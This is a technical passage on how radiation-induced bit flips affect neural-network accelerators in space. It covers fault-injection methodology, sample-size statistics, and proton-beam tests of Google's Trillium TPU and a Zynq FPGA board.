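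The earlier network of 25 million 8-bit weights has about 2 upsets a day. The 2025 review lists a 0.25 per cent probability that a flip is harmful for the 8-bit form of ResNet-50, an image classifier of about the same size. At that probability, the network would have a harmful flip roughly every 200 days. At 1.6 per cent, the top of the range, it would have one roughly every month.

The true interval could be shorter, because the 0.25 per cent figure comes from faults in activations, each of which could affect only one image. A flipped weight stays in place for thousands of images and can change a decision if just one of them has a narrow margin.

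## Testing with simulated faults

Most of the percentages in the previous section came from fault injection, in which researchers flip bits on purpose and count the wrong answers. The method is inexpensive, and an engineer can repeat it whenever the network changes. But the engineer chooses what kind of fault to simulate, and a real particle may cause a different kind.

### One injection, step by step

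Suppose the example network of 25 million 8-bit weights is a cloud detector. The engineer runs it without faults on a set of test pictures and saves the outputs as a reference. An injection program then picks one of the 200 million weight bits at random, flips it, runs the network on the same pictures again, compares the outputs with the reference, and restores the bit before picking another.

A test should compare the network's answers under simulated faults with its own fault-free answers, not with the true labels. If the network already mistakes a snowfield for cloud, a bit flip that doesn't change that answer has caused no error, and counting it as a failure would overstate the failure rate.

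A flipped weight should stay wrong for the whole set of pictures, as it would in orbit, while a flipped activation should affect only one picture. The program has to flip an activation during the calculation, because the activation does not exist before then. *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training* (2025) describes a tool that flips activations this way in networks with integer arithmetic. The tool adds a step to each layer, between the conversion to integers and the conversion back, that flips the chosen bits.

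The program classifies each run by its outcome. Yang, Papadimitriou and colleagues use four categories in *GPU Reliability Assessment*: no effect, silent data corruption (SDC), a timeout, and a crash with no output, which they count as a detected unrecoverable error (DUE). For a neural network, the engineer should also record which silent errors are critical.

Counting every changed output can affect which part of the network looks weakest, and might lead an engineer to protect the wrong one. *Vision Transformer Reliability Evaluation on the Coral Edge TPU* (Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues, 2025) reports neutron-beam tests of image-classifying transformers on a small Google accelerator. The transformer layers had the highest error rate, but errors in the patch embedding, the step that cuts the image into squares and encodes them, were more likely to change the predicted class.

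### Where to inject the fault

At the highest level, a fault-injection program changes a number in a tensor, the array that holds a layer's weights or activations. One level down, it changes the result of a single machine instruction on a real processor, as NVBitFI does on NVIDIA GPUs. A microarchitecture simulator models a chip's caches and register files, so it can also inject faults into storage that the software being tested is not using at that moment.

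A register-transfer level (RTL) description of a circuit specifies every register and what it does in each clock cycle. On a physical FPGA, the engineer flips configuration bits while the circuit runs, as Darvishi did in eight regions of a chip.

The run times in the table come mainly from two comparisons. Yang and colleagues ran the same GPU programs at two levels. In *ENFOR-SA*, Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues (2026) timed the first layer of ResNet-50 on a simulated chip with an 8-by-8 systolic array.

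| Level | What the engineer can flip | What the test leaves out | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software tensors | Weights, activations, layer outputs | Control signals, registers inside the arithmetic units | Close to ordinary inference |
| Instructions | Results of executed instructions | Caches, idle registers, scheduling circuits | 10 machine-days |
| Microarchitecture simulation | Caches, register files, shared memory | Most logic and control circuits | 1,258 machine-days for the same programs |
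| Circuit description | Any register in the design | Everything outside the simulated design | 1 hour 16 minutes for one layer |
| Live FPGA | Configuration bits | Faults in other chips, and most short-lived data | Real time, plus a repair after each flip |

The right level for injecting faults depends on which part of the computer is being tested. In slides from a talk, Rech (2024) notes that a single flipped bit is a simple and well-studied model for faults in memory, whereas faults in logic leave complicated patterns in the output that are largely unknown for complex chips. Flipping a bit in a weight in software is therefore close to what a particle does to an unprotected weight in DRAM. Testing the effects of a flip in an accelerator's control circuits requires a circuit description or a particle beam.

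Fault tests of the same circuit can give very different results at different levels of abstraction. Ahmadilivani, Cherezova and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Assessment of Deep Neural Networks and Accelerators Across Design Stages*, used four methods on a tensor core, a block that multiplies small matrices. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, the share of injected faults that changed the result was 87 per cent in a simplified model of the buffers and accumulators, 64 per cent in a circuit simulation, 33 per cent in an abstract graph of the adders and multipliers, and 5 per cent in an emulation of the circuit's gates.

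They attribute the gap between simulation and emulation to the number of storage elements in each version of the circuit. That cannot be the whole explanation, because both versions of a tensor core they tested for another number format, posit, had 20,352 storage elements. The results were still 76 per cent in simulation and 27 per cent in emulation. Before multiplying a published percentage by an upset rate, an engineer should therefore check which bits the test covered, how it chose them and what it counted as an error.

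### How many faults to inject

Testing every bit is rarely practical, so engineers inject a random sample. The usual formula for its size comes from *Statistical Fault Injection*, a 2009 paper by Leveugle and colleagues:

n = N / [1 + e² × (N − 1) / (t² × p × (1 − p))]

N is the number of possible faults, e is the margin of error, and p is the expected fraction of harmful faults. The constant t is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence and 2.58 for 99 per cent. If p is unknown, 0.5 is the safe choice because it gives the largest sample.

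For the cloud detector, N is 2×10⁸. With a margin of one percentage point (e = 0.01), 99 per cent confidence and p = 0.5:

n = 2×10⁸ / [1 + 0.0001 × 2×10⁸ / 1.664] ≈ 16,640

The size of the network hardly affects the number of injections needed. In *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*, Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues calculate that ResNet-20, which has 17.2 million possible faults, needs 16,625 injections. The cloud detector has almost twelve times as many possible faults but needs only 15 more injections.

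A margin of one percentage point is too wide to be useful for a rare failure, though. If the true rate is 0.25 per cent, as in the earlier estimate for ResNet-50, the result could be anywhere from zero to 1.25 per cent. At 2 upsets a day, that range runs from no harmful flips to one every 40 days.

A margin of 0.05 percentage points would narrow the range to between 0.20 and 0.30 per cent, or one harmful flip every 170 to 250 days. This takes 6.4 million injections if p is assumed to be 0.5, but about 66,000 if p is assumed to be 0.0025, because the variance, p(1 − p), is smaller when failures are rare. At one second each, 66,000 injections would take about 18 hours.

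The engineer does not know p at the start but can estimate it during the test by injecting a few thousand faults, calculating the margin from the failure rate so far, and continuing until the margin is small enough. In *An Effective Iterative Statistical Fault Injection Methodology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ruospo, Sonza Reorda and colleagues refined this method and compared it with setting the sample size in advance by assuming p = 0.5. For a margin of 0.01 points, the refined method needed about 66 per cent fewer injections for ResNet-20 and 90 per cent fewer for MobileNetV2, another image classifier.

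This approach risks stopping too early. If the true failure rate is 0.25 per cent, there is a 29 per cent chance that the first 500 injections produce no failures. The usual formula then gives a margin of error of zero, as if the answer were exact. A cautious engineer would wait for at least a few dozen failures before trusting the margin.

A sample that is large enough for the whole network may be far too small for one layer. If 16,625 injections are spread evenly over ResNet-20's weights, only 27 fall in the first layer, where the margin of error could be as wide as 25 percentage points. Ruospo and colleagues calculate that this layer alone needs 10,389 injections, and that all 20 layers need 307,650. Measuring every bit position in every layer takes 4.9 million injections. They reduced this to 207,837 by estimating p, the probability that a fault causes a failure, for each bit position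 from how far a flip there would move the weights.

To check these samples, they also injected all 17.2 million faults, which took about 37 days. They tested each bit twice, once stuck at 0 and once stuck at 1. One of the two always matches the bit's correct value and changes nothing, so the harmful fraction would be twice as high for radiation upsets, which flip the bit.

### Fault patterns from particle beams

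Injecting more faults makes an estimate more precise, but the estimate can still be wrong if the simulated faults are unrealistic. The best check is to compare the results of fault injection with those of particle beam tests, as researchers have done for space neural networks since the 1990s.

In *Robustness against S.E.U. of an artificial neural network space application* (1996), a team from French laboratories and the French space agency studied a network that recognised whistlers, natural radio signals that travel through the charged gas around Earth. The network ran on LNeuro, a chip designed for neural networks. The team simulated upsets in software and exposed the hardware to heavy ions, and both tests suggested that the network tolerated faults well. This is weak evidence about modern accelerators, which hold far more data and have much more complicated control circuits.

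Beam tests of memory have since shown that single bit flips can be a small part of the damage. Matana Luza, Ruospo and colleagues (2021), in *Emulating the Effects of Radiation-Induced Soft-Errors*, exposed a commercial 64-megabit DRAM chip to neutrons and found three types of fault. Some bits flipped and stayed wrong until the next write. Some cells stuck at one value, temporarily or permanently, and rewriting them did not help. Other faults, probably in the circuits that serve many cells, corrupted up to 2,048 addresses at once.

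At the measured rates, these block errors made up only about 1.5 per cent of events, but they would account for about 97 per cent of the corrupted addresses if every block were as large as the largest. The Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter's recorder had a similar pattern in flight.

Matana Luza and colleagues then wrote a software emulator that injects all three types at their measured rates. They used it on the weights and biases of LeNet-5, a small image network, in three number formats. They also ran the same networks with their parameters stored in a memory chip under the neutron beam, and the emulator reproduced the faulty behaviour seen there. An engineer can use such a tool to test a different network without paying for another beam session, as long as the memory chip is the same.

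Flipping more bits in each injection also raises the estimated damage. In the tensor-core emulation by Ahmadilivani and colleagues, the share of faults that changed a floating-point result rose from 5 per cent with one flip to 10.5 per cent with two and 23 per cent with six. They chose the positions at random, but Wang and colleagues note that the errors from one particle tend to be close together. Realistic multi-bit injection therefore requires knowing the memory's physical layout, in order to flip cells that are neighbours on the chip.

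Yang and colleagues injected only single-bit flips, not multi-bit faults, because earlier research had found that single flips contribute most to a processor's total vulnerability. The argument is reasonable when comparing programs on a GPU, but less convincing for a DRAM chip with block errors.

### Rectangles of wrong values in Google's TPUs

Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) multiply matrices with systolic arrays. In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Coelho, Sadati and colleagues (2026) exposed TPUs to neutrons, protons and heavy ions, for a total exposure equivalent to 104 million years on the ground and more than 1,000 years of a space mission. The faults corrupted localised rectangular regions of a layer's output tensor rather than single values.

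A common form of software injection flips one bit in one output value, so it cannot produce a rectangular patch of wrong values. This matters because the GPU tests that Dennis and Pope describe suggest that a network may tolerate one wrong value more easily than a whole patch.

A systolic array can spread a single flip along a whole row or column, so the result does not mean that each particle flipped many bits. Injecting one flip per test can therefore be realistic if the engineer puts it in the right register and lets the hardware model spread the error. A test that puts the flip directly in the layer's output skips this spreading.

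Coelho and colleagues used the beam results to build a software injector, TPU-FI. *Reliability analysis of deep learning accelerators via software-level fault injection* (Sadati Seyedmahaleh, 2025), a thesis on the same tool, explains the approach. The injector takes error patterns from a small number of hardware experiments and reproduces them inside the TensorFlow routines that carry out a layer's arithmetic. The network otherwise runs as ordinary software.

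TPU-FI predicted the TPUs' failure rates to within a factor of 1.7 of the beam results on average. If the beam results implied one failure a year, a prediction off by that factor would be one every 7 or 20 months. This error is small compared with the error in an orbit's upset rate, which can be wrong by a factor of ten. But the injector's patterns came from beam tests of the same type of chip, so the agreement is not evidence that the injector would work for another accelerator.

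Coelho and colleagues then injected 6 million faults in software, far more than a beam test could produce, to compare fault types, networks, layers and inputs. Fully connected and convolutional layers were the most vulnerable. The path a fault took through the network also depended on the input, especially in models that use attention.

### Combining software and circuit simulation

Another way to get realistic error patterns is to simulate the systolic array itself. Doing this for every layer would take far too long, so Tonetto and colleagues simulate only the part with the fault. Their tool ENFOR-SA runs the network in the PyTorch software library. At the chosen layer, it sends one small tile of the matrix multiplication to a cycle-by-cycle model of the array, flips a bit in one of the simulated registers, and puts the result back into the layer's output. The rest of the network then runs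 in PyTorch.

Running the first layer of ResNet-50 this way took 5.9 seconds, compared with 1 hour 16 minutes for a simulation of the whole chip. The average speed-up across five array sizes was 569-fold. Injecting faults this way into ten networks took only 6 per cent longer on average than injecting them purely in software.

Tonetto and colleagues used this speed to run nearly 42 million injections across both methods. On average, 2.98 per cent of the software faults changed the predicted class, compared with 0.55 per cent of the faults in the array's registers. The gap varied widely between networks.

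| Network | Critical faults, software injection | Critical faults, ENFOR-SA |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 0.97% | 0.61% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.97% | 0.34% |
| MobileNetV2 | 2.67% | 1.00% |
| DeiT-T, a small vision transformer | 9.95% | 0.91% |

The software figures would mislead someone choosing between networks, even if they are treated as a safe overestimate. DeiT-T is almost four times as vulnerable as MobileNetV2 under software injection, but slightly less vulnerable when the faults are in the array.

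The array masks many faults before they reach the software. In the configuration that Tonetto and colleagues tested, weights moved through the array from left to right, so a fault in one of the last columns reached few other units and had fewer chances to corrupt a result.

ENFOR-SA can also flip control signals, which have no counterpart in a software tensor. Every unit in the simulated array has a "valid" signal that makes it use the incoming numbers. If a particle clears this signal for one cycle, the unit skips a multiplication and its sum is wrong.

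A second signal makes a unit replace its running sum with the one from the unit above. This should happen only while the array loads or unloads data. If a flip switches the signal on during a calculation, the unit loses its own sum and passes the signal down, so every unit below it in the column also loses its sum. Faults near the top of the array are therefore the most harmful, and a designer who can protect only part of the array could start there. Tests that flipped only weights and activations would not have revealed this pattern.

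Tonetto and colleagues checked ENFOR-SA's accuracy by injecting the same faults with HDFIT, an established but slower simulator, and got identical output matrices. This shows that ENFOR-SA simulates the circuit correctly, but it does not show that real particles strike the registers in the same proportions as the simulated faults. ENFOR-SA also leaves out the memories and the main controller around the array, so it cannot estimate how often a fault there would hang the accelerator.

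In *The Anatomy of a Misprediction*, Tonetto, Pimenta and colleagues (2026) combined simulated faults with real radiation tests. They exposed TPUs to neutron and proton beams, then used the results alongside hardware simulation and software fault injection to trace errors from the chip to the network's wrong predictions. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) points out that a beam test shows only a fault's outcome. Simulation can show which register could have caused that outcome, and software injection can show whether the network would tolerate the fault. Tonetto, Pimenta and colleagues identified specific error patterns that lead to wrong predictions, which a designer could use to decide which circuits to protect.

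### Choosing the test images

Even realistic faults can give a misleading result if the test images are too easy. Ahmadilivani and colleagues studied this with two vision transformers, ViT and Swin, and the 50,000 test images of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. They measured a network's confidence on each image as the gap between its two highest class probabilities. Then they ran the networks on GPUs in a neutron beam, using batches of 32 images.

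The batches with the lowest confidence had on average 7.8 times as many critical errors as random batches. The ratio reached 22 in the most extreme comparison, but this figure is uncertain. At the average neutron exposure, the published error rates correspond to about 27 critical errors for a low-confidence batch and only two to five for a random one.

Their software tests are stronger evidence because they cover all the images the networks classified correctly. The team multiplied a row or block of activations by a chosen factor to imitate the patterns that hardware faults produce. When ViT scored its top two classes almost equally, 52 per cent of these faults changed its answer. At a confidence of about 0.9, only 1.5 per cent did. These faults were larger than most single bit flips, so the percentages do not apply to random upsets, but random upsets probably also change the answer more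 often on hard images than on easy ones.

Suppose that 5 per cent of a satellite's pictures are hard to classify, perhaps because they show thin cloud over snow. If half of all faults change the answer on these pictures and 1.5 per cent do on the rest, the overall rate is:

0.05 × 50% + 0.95 × 1.5% ≈ 3.9%

A random batch of 32 pictures has about a one in five chance of containing no hard ones, and a test on such a batch would give 1.5 per cent. It is safer to test easy and hard pictures separately and weight the results by how often each type occurs in orbit. Pictures from the mission's camera are better for this than a standard benchmark, which may have a different share of hard pictures.

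### When protection only seems to work

Engineers also use fault injection to test protection, but the level at which they inject faults can hide a failure. Yang and colleagues modified 11 GPU programs, mostly for scientific computing and data processing, to do every calculation three times and take a majority vote. They then tested the protected programs at two levels, with 3,000 injections in each experiment, which gave a margin of error of about 2.35 percentage points at 99 per cent confidence.

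The vote eliminated the silent errors caused by faults injected into the results of instructions. Some silent errors remained when the faults were injected into a simulated chip's caches and registers, and in one part of a program they became more common.

The remaining errors can arise after the vote. The program writes its final answer to a cache, where it stays until the hardware copies it to main memory. No later instruction reads the answer, so the program cannot detect a bit flipped by a particle before the copy. Instruction-level injection cannot reproduce this fault because it changes only the values that instructions produce.

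The protected programs also took about three times as long to run and used three times as much memory, which gave faults more chances to occur. Crashes and timeouts became more common in most parts of the programs, and some parts became more vulnerable overall.

Even when the programs had no protection, the two levels of fault injection often gave different results for which of two programs was more vulnerable. Yang and colleagues found this in 23 of the 55 possible pairs of the 11 programs. For a matrix program called LUD, instruction-level injection gave a silent error rate of 74 per cent, which would make it a top candidate for protection. In the simulated chip, its silent error rate was extremely low, partly because most faults hit storage that the program was not using.

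A neural network on a satellite could have the same weakness if its software checks the class scores and then leaves them in memory until another program reads them. To test for this, the engineer should also inject faults into the stored scores after the final check, and into the check's code and data.

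## Testing in a particle beam

Unlike fault injection, a particle beam hits every circuit in its path, including those that no simulation covers, and can deliver years of orbital radiation in minutes. Few teams have tested a complete neural-network computer this way, and their results differ on whether it is more likely to stop or to give a wrong answer without reporting an error.

### Setting up the test

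Engineers first choose a particle. Neutrons reproduce the radiation near the ground, protons reproduce most of the radiation in low orbits, and heavy ions reproduce cosmic rays. ESA's *Single Event Effects Test Method and Guidelines* (2014) requires a heavy-ion beam to reach at least 40 micrometres into silicon. A beam with that range can't get through most chip packages, so engineers usually have to open the package or thin the silicon. Protons of 200 MeV can pass through six circuit boards, so they are convenient for testing a whole computer.

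Protons cause most upsets by breaking up nuclei, so their energy matters. ESA accepts proton beams of 20 to 200 MeV. Guertin's *Lessons and Recommendations for Board-Level Testing with Protons* recommends at least 190 MeV for tests of whole boards. Faster protons produce more energetic fragments, and each proton deposits less dose, so the board wears out more slowly during the test. Guertin also advises keeping heat sinks out of the beam, because metal slows and scatters the protons.

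The width of the beam determines which parts the test covers. If a narrow beam hits only the accelerator chip, any error probably began there, but the test doesn't measure the failure rate of the memory or the host computer. A test with a wide beam measures the failure rate of the whole system but makes it hard to tell which part failed.

The beam also has to be weak enough for the test equipment to keep up. Guertin suggests at least 10 seconds between events. At a higher intensity, a second particle could cause a fault while the computer is still recovering from the first, which would almost never happen in orbit.

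As in fault injection, the engineer first saves the network's fault-free outputs as a reference. During the test, a computer outside the beam should compare each new output with this reference, because a particle could corrupt the reference or the comparison program if they were in the beam. Comparing only the winning class detects critical SDCs but misses the rest.

Guertin's list for the test log includes the time, the flux, the fluence, the position of the board and the software it was running. For a neural network, the log should also record every answer in sequence. A total of 40 wrong answers could come from 40 separate faults or from one fault that lasted for 40 pictures, and the two cases call for different protection.

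### Counting events

Engineers should count each fault once, when its effects begin, however many wrong answers follow. If they counted every wrong answer, a single corrupted weight could raise the apparent upset rate a thousandfold. The cross section is then:

cross section = number of onsets / fluence while the test could detect them

The restriction on fluence matters because no test monitors for errors continuously. A particle that strikes while the computer is rebooting or saving a log may have no visible effect, so counting the fluence from those periods makes the hardware look more robust than it is. For latch-up tests, ESA asks engineers to keep this dead time below 20 per cent of the active time.

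Beam tests of whole computers often produce only a few events, so chance has a large effect on the result. If events are independent and their average rate is steady, the count follows a Poisson distribution. The table gives the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true average at each count.

| Events counted | Range for the true average |
|---|---|
| 0 | below 3.0 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 2 | 0.24 to 7.2 |
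| 7 | 2.8 to 14.4 |
| 100 | 81 to 122 |

The limit of 3.0 for a test with no events comes from the earlier formula for P, because the chance of seeing none, e^(−N), is 5 per cent when N is 3.0. A test with no events in 10¹⁰ protons per square centimetre therefore puts the cross section below 3×10⁻¹⁰ square centimetres. Guertin instead uses 3.7, the top of a two-sided 95 per cent interval, which is slightly more cautious.

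At a million protons per square centimetre per day, a cross section of 3×10⁻¹⁰ cm² would mean one event in about nine years. A beam test of this length with no events would be reassuring for one satellite on a short mission, but a fleet of 100 such satellites could still have an event every month or so.

These ranges cover only random variation in the count, not errors in measuring the beam or differences between chips of the same type. ESA recommends testing three samples and requires at least two.

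### Google's test of the Trillium TPU

Google is studying whether to put data centres in orbit, using the TPUs it uses on the ground. Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, report a proton test of one of these chips, Trillium, and of the AMD server that controls it. They describe this as the first published radiation test of such a high-performance accelerator.

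The test used 67 MeV protons from a cyclotron at the University of California, Davis. The beam came through an opening 8 centimetres wide, so it covered both the processor and the stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it. The chip could not run at full power without its heat sinks, so the team aimed the beam from below to avoid the largest one. The protons still had to cross the chassis, a smaller heat sink and the circuit board, so they reached the silicon with a spread of energies below 67 MeV.

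The team ran three kinds of test. Memory tests wrote patterns to the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and read them back, logging any errors and continuing. Arithmetic tests kept the arithmetic units busy with little memory traffic, and transformer tests ran a complete transformer model to represent normal use. The arithmetic and transformer tests stopped at the first significant error.

Google gives the results as the radiation dose per event. The unit is the rad, which equals 0.01 joules of absorbed energy per kilogram of material. In this beam, one rad corresponded to about 7.9 million protons per square centimetre, so the cross section is:

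cross section = 1 / (7.9×10⁶ × rads per event)

The team estimates that a TPU in a low, sun-synchronous orbit would receive about 150 rad a year behind shielding equivalent to 10 millimetres of aluminium. Dividing this annual dose by the dose per event gives the number of events per year.

| Event | Rads per event | Cross section (cm² per chip) | Events per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent data corruption | 14.4 to 20, depending on the program | 6 to 9×10⁻⁹ | 8.8 (at 17 rad) |
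| Uncorrectable HBM error | 44 | 3×10⁻⁹ | 3.4 |
| Functional interrupt of the chip | 5,000 | about 2×10⁻¹¹ | 0.03 |
| Crash from the host's processor | 450 | not given | 0.33 |
| Crash from the host's memory | 400 | not given | 0.38 |

Most of the silent errors began in the chip's logic and SRAM. The HBM's error-correcting code detected the errors it could not correct and stopped the program. The HBM's firmware reports corrected errors only above a fixed threshold, so the team could not calculate the ratio of corrected to uncorrectable errors.

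The figure of 44 rad is based on 203 events, so its counting uncertainty is about 14 per cent. The paper gives no event counts for silent errors or functional interrupts. The most heavily exposed chip received 15,000 rad and would have had only about three functional interrupts at the average rate, so the interrupt figure is probably much less certain.

On a satellite, the two kinds of host crash would together occur about once every 17 months. That is far more often than the TPU itself would crash, but much less often than silent errors would occur.

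Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also give the silent error rate as roughly one per 3 million inferences, assuming one inference per second. At that speed, a year has 31.5 million inferences, so 8.8 errors per year is one per 3.6 million. The more sensitive program, with one error per 14.4 rad, has a rate of one per 3.0 million.

The number of silent errors per year is more useful for planning than the rate per inference, because it depends on how long the chip runs and hardly at all on how many inferences it completes. A chip that made 100 inferences a second would still have about nine silent errors a year, although its error rate per inference would be 100 times lower. An orbiting data centre with 1,000 TPUs would have about 24 silent errors a day.

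The rate per inference also assumes that every silent error spoils only one inference. The transformer test stopped at the first error, so it could not measure how long an error lasts. If each fault lasted an hour, it would affect 3,600 inferences, and about one answer in 1,000 would be wrong. Most faults in arithmetic circuits probably disappear much sooner, because the chip keeps overwriting its registers. A wrong control setting might last until someone restarts the program.

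Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think the silent error rate is probably acceptable for inference. They are more cautious about training, where a silent error can change the weights and affect everything the network learns afterwards.

### Does a rad in the beam equal a rad in orbit?

Google's yearly figures assume that each rad in orbit causes as many errors as each rad in the beam. But dose measures all the energy that particles deposit, while most proton upsets come from rare collisions with nuclei. ESA gives the relationship between dose and fluence:

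dose (rad) = 1.6×10⁻⁵ × fluence × LET

Google's conversion of 7.9 million protons per rad corresponds to an LET of 0.0079, which is about right for a 67 MeV proton in silicon. A 100 MeV proton has an LET of about 0.006, so one rad takes about 10 million of them. If they are as likely to hit a nucleus as 67 MeV protons are, each rad causes about 30 per cent more collisions. The slower protons that emerged from the heat sink have a higher LET, so they cause fewer collisions per rad. Protons in orbit have a wide range of energies, and this alone could make the yearly estimates wrong by tens of per cent.

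The lack of a heavy-ion test is a more serious gap. Cosmic rays contribute little to the dose, but the upset rate of Gaia's processors rose and fell with them. A proton beam produces few heavy fragments inside the chip. Guertin estimates that 10¹¹ protons per square centimetre produce only about 10⁵ fragments, whereas an ordinary heavy-ion test delivers 10⁷ ions at each LET. The fragments also travel only about 10 micrometres, so they are an especially poor test of circuits that collect charge from deep in the silicon.

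Guertin considers proton-only testing fairly good for the orbit of the International Space Station, where Earth's magnetic field reduces cosmic rays about fourfold, but inadequate for most other orbits. Google's planned orbit passes close to the poles, where the field gives less protection. The figures of 8.8 and 3.4 events a year therefore leave out a contribution from cosmic rays that nobody has measured for this chip. A proton test predicts frequent events better than rare ones, so the rate of silent errors is probably more reliable than the rate of functional interrupts.

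Heavy ions could also damage the chip permanently, for instance through latch-up. One TPU received 15,000 rad, which corresponds to 1.2×10¹¹ protons per square centimetre. Under Guertin's guidance, which assumes faster protons than Google used, a board that survives 10¹¹ protons without damage could still have a destructive failure about every 330 days in the space station's orbit. A chip that survived the whole exposure undamaged could therefore fail well before the end of a five-year mission.

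*Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Beals, 2025), Google's summary of the work, describes the chips as "surprisingly radiation-hard", referring to accumulated dose. The HBM began to behave irregularly after 2,000 rad, nearly three times the 750 rad that Google expects over five years, and no chip failed permanently from dose. But tolerating accumulated dose does not prevent upsets. At one silent error per 17 rad, a chip would have about 44 while accumulating those 750 rad.

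Flight data could test the conversion, and a satellite with four TPUs has been in orbit since 1 October 2026 (Rojas, 2026, *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*).

### A Linux computer that answered "bird"

Google's test measured how often errors begin. In a proton test published in September 2026, Memon and colleagues also recorded what happened after an error began. They used an Ultra96-V2 board, a small computer of a kind that satellite builders can easily buy. Its Zynq chip combines an ordinary processor, which ran Linux, with an FPGA, which held an open-source neural-network accelerator called Tensil. The team added no protection against radiation.

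The hardware accelerator ran ResNet-20 on ten pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard image collection with ten classes. The pictures covered six of the classes and included no birds. The network classified all ten pictures correctly before the test.

The test ran in blocks that started about 40 seconds apart. At the start of each block, the computer loaded a fresh configuration into the FPGA, tested 10 megabytes of memory and measured the power supply. It then classified 100 randomly chosen pictures in 2.3 seconds, measured the power again, and reloaded the FPGA and the network's weights. A laptop outside the beam room collected the results.

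The team used protons of 20, 40 and 58 MeV, at a flux of about 10 million protons per square centimetre per second. In the first two runs, the beam was 2.5 centimetres wide and covered mainly the Zynq chip. In the later runs, it was about 4 centimetres wide and also covered the external memory and other parts of the board.

Seven interruptions stopped the work. The operators tried the mildest remedy first and moved to stronger ones if it failed. Restarting the program was enough for two, and four needed at least a reboot or a board reset. In the seventh, the board repeatedly failed to boot while the beam was on. It recovered after the operators turned off the beam and cut the power, so it is unclear which step was necessary. Under the wide beam, interruptions came every 2 to 13 minutes on average and booting took about a minute, so new faults may have kept interrupting the boot.

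Two other events produced wrong answers without stopping anything. In one, at 40 MeV, the network misclassified three of the 100 pictures in a block. The log recorded only the totals for that block, so the three errors could have come from one fault or several.

The other event occurred at 58 MeV. The network classified 61 pictures correctly and then labeled the remaining 39 "bird", whatever they showed. The table gives the monitor readings for this block.

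| Monitor | When it checked | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Continuously | Running, no error |
| Time between answers | Every picture | 23 to 24 milliseconds, as usual |
| Linux kernel log | Continuously | No related message |
| Memory test | Once, before the pictures | Passed |
| Power supply | Before and after the pictures | Normal |
| Comparison with the correct class | Every picture | 39 wrong answers |

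Some of these normal readings provide very little information. The memory test covered only 0.5 per cent of the board's memory and finished before the error began. The accelerator's software does not write to the kernel log, so its errors would not appear there. Only the comparison with the correct class, which the team had added for the experiment, detected the fault. A satellite classifying new pictures could not make this comparison because it would not have the correct answers.

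### What caused the wrong answers?

The sequence of answers rules out two simple causes. The last correct answer was "dog", so the computer was not repeating an old result. The scores had not all become zero either, because the program would then have chosen the first class in the list, "airplane".

Memon and colleagues suggest three remaining possibilities: a corrupted weight or bias, a stuck circuit in the accelerator, or damaged instructions that made the accelerator skip some layers. A corrupted bias in the last layer fits the pattern well, since this kind of fault made the U-Net described earlier assign one class to every pixel.

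The reload at the end of the block should have repaired all three kinds of fault. But the next block failed to start, as also happened after the event with three wrong answers. If the fault that caused the "birds" also stopped the next block, it must have been somewhere the reload could not reach, such as Linux or another part of the memory. The "birds" and the failed start could also have had separate causes. The team did not save the network's scores or check the weights in memory, so the cause remains unknown.

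The scheduled reload also cleared the fault, so the test did not show how long it would have lasted. The wrong answers continued for about 0.9 seconds, the time left in the block. On a satellite that reloaded its network once a day, the same fault might have continued for hours.

All nine events began under the wide beam, which suggests that parts outside the Zynq chip contributed. The unprotected external memory is an obvious candidate. But every wide-beam run came after both narrow-beam runs, when the board had already absorbed a considerable dose, so the order of the runs could also explain the difference. The probability of such a difference in interruptions arising by chance ranges from 1.6 to 46 per cent, depending on how one interprets some ambiguous log entries and timings.

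### How often the Zynq board failed

For the wide beam, the team calculated these cross sections for the whole computer. The last column applies them to the earlier example of a million protons per square centimetre per day.

| Event | Count | Cross section (cm²) | 95% range (cm²) | Average interval in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interruption | 7 | 3.6×10⁻¹⁰ | 1.5 to 7.5×10⁻¹⁰ | 8 years (4 to 18) |
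| Silent event | 2 | 1.6×10⁻¹⁰ | 0.2 to 5.9×10⁻¹⁰ | 17 years (5 to 137) |

With only two silent events, the highest plausible rate is about 30 times the lowest. The number of interruptions is also uncertain, because the log entries after some crashes are hard to separate. The team counted four interruptions at 58 MeV, but the log could also be read as showing only one or two. The intervals apply only to protons, since this test used no heavy ions either.

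Missing records add another uncertainty. The computer started 92 blocks and finished 83, but the team has the network's answers for only 62. Usable records exist for 42 of the 43 blocks at 20 MeV, but for only 20 of the 49 at 40 and 58 MeV, where both silent events occurred.

To allow for the missing records, the team reduced the fluence in each run in proportion to the share of blocks without answers. This correction is valid if those blocks averaged as many errors as the others. But at 58 MeV, eight finished blocks had no answers, and the processor's on-chip memory reported corrected errors in those eight and no others. If faults caused both the reports and the loss of the records, these blocks may also have had more silent errors, which would make the true rate higher than the table shows.

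The network was also classifying pictures for only about 2.3 of every 40 seconds, or 6 per cent of the time, while the fluence in the calculation covers the whole period. Faults that matter only while the network is running would therefore be up to 17 times as frequent as calculated on a satellite that ran it continuously. The fault behind the "birds" took effect between two pictures, so it may belong to this group. A weight could have been corrupted earlier, while the computer was still testing its memory, so the correction for such faults would be smaller.

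### Why the share of silent errors differs

The TPU had 2.6 silent errors for every detected one, while the Zynq board had 3.5 interruptions for every silent event. The tests differed in what the beam covered, what counted as an error and how much of the time was monitored for errors.

On the Zynq board, the processor running Linux shared a chip with the accelerator, so the beam hit both, and Linux crashes added to the detected errors. Google tested the TPU and its host separately. But adding the host's crashes to the TPU's detected errors lowers the ratio only from 2.6 to 2.1, so most of the difference must have another cause. The TPU also has far more arithmetic circuits and on-chip memory than the small Tensil accelerator, so a particle can cause a silent error in many more places.

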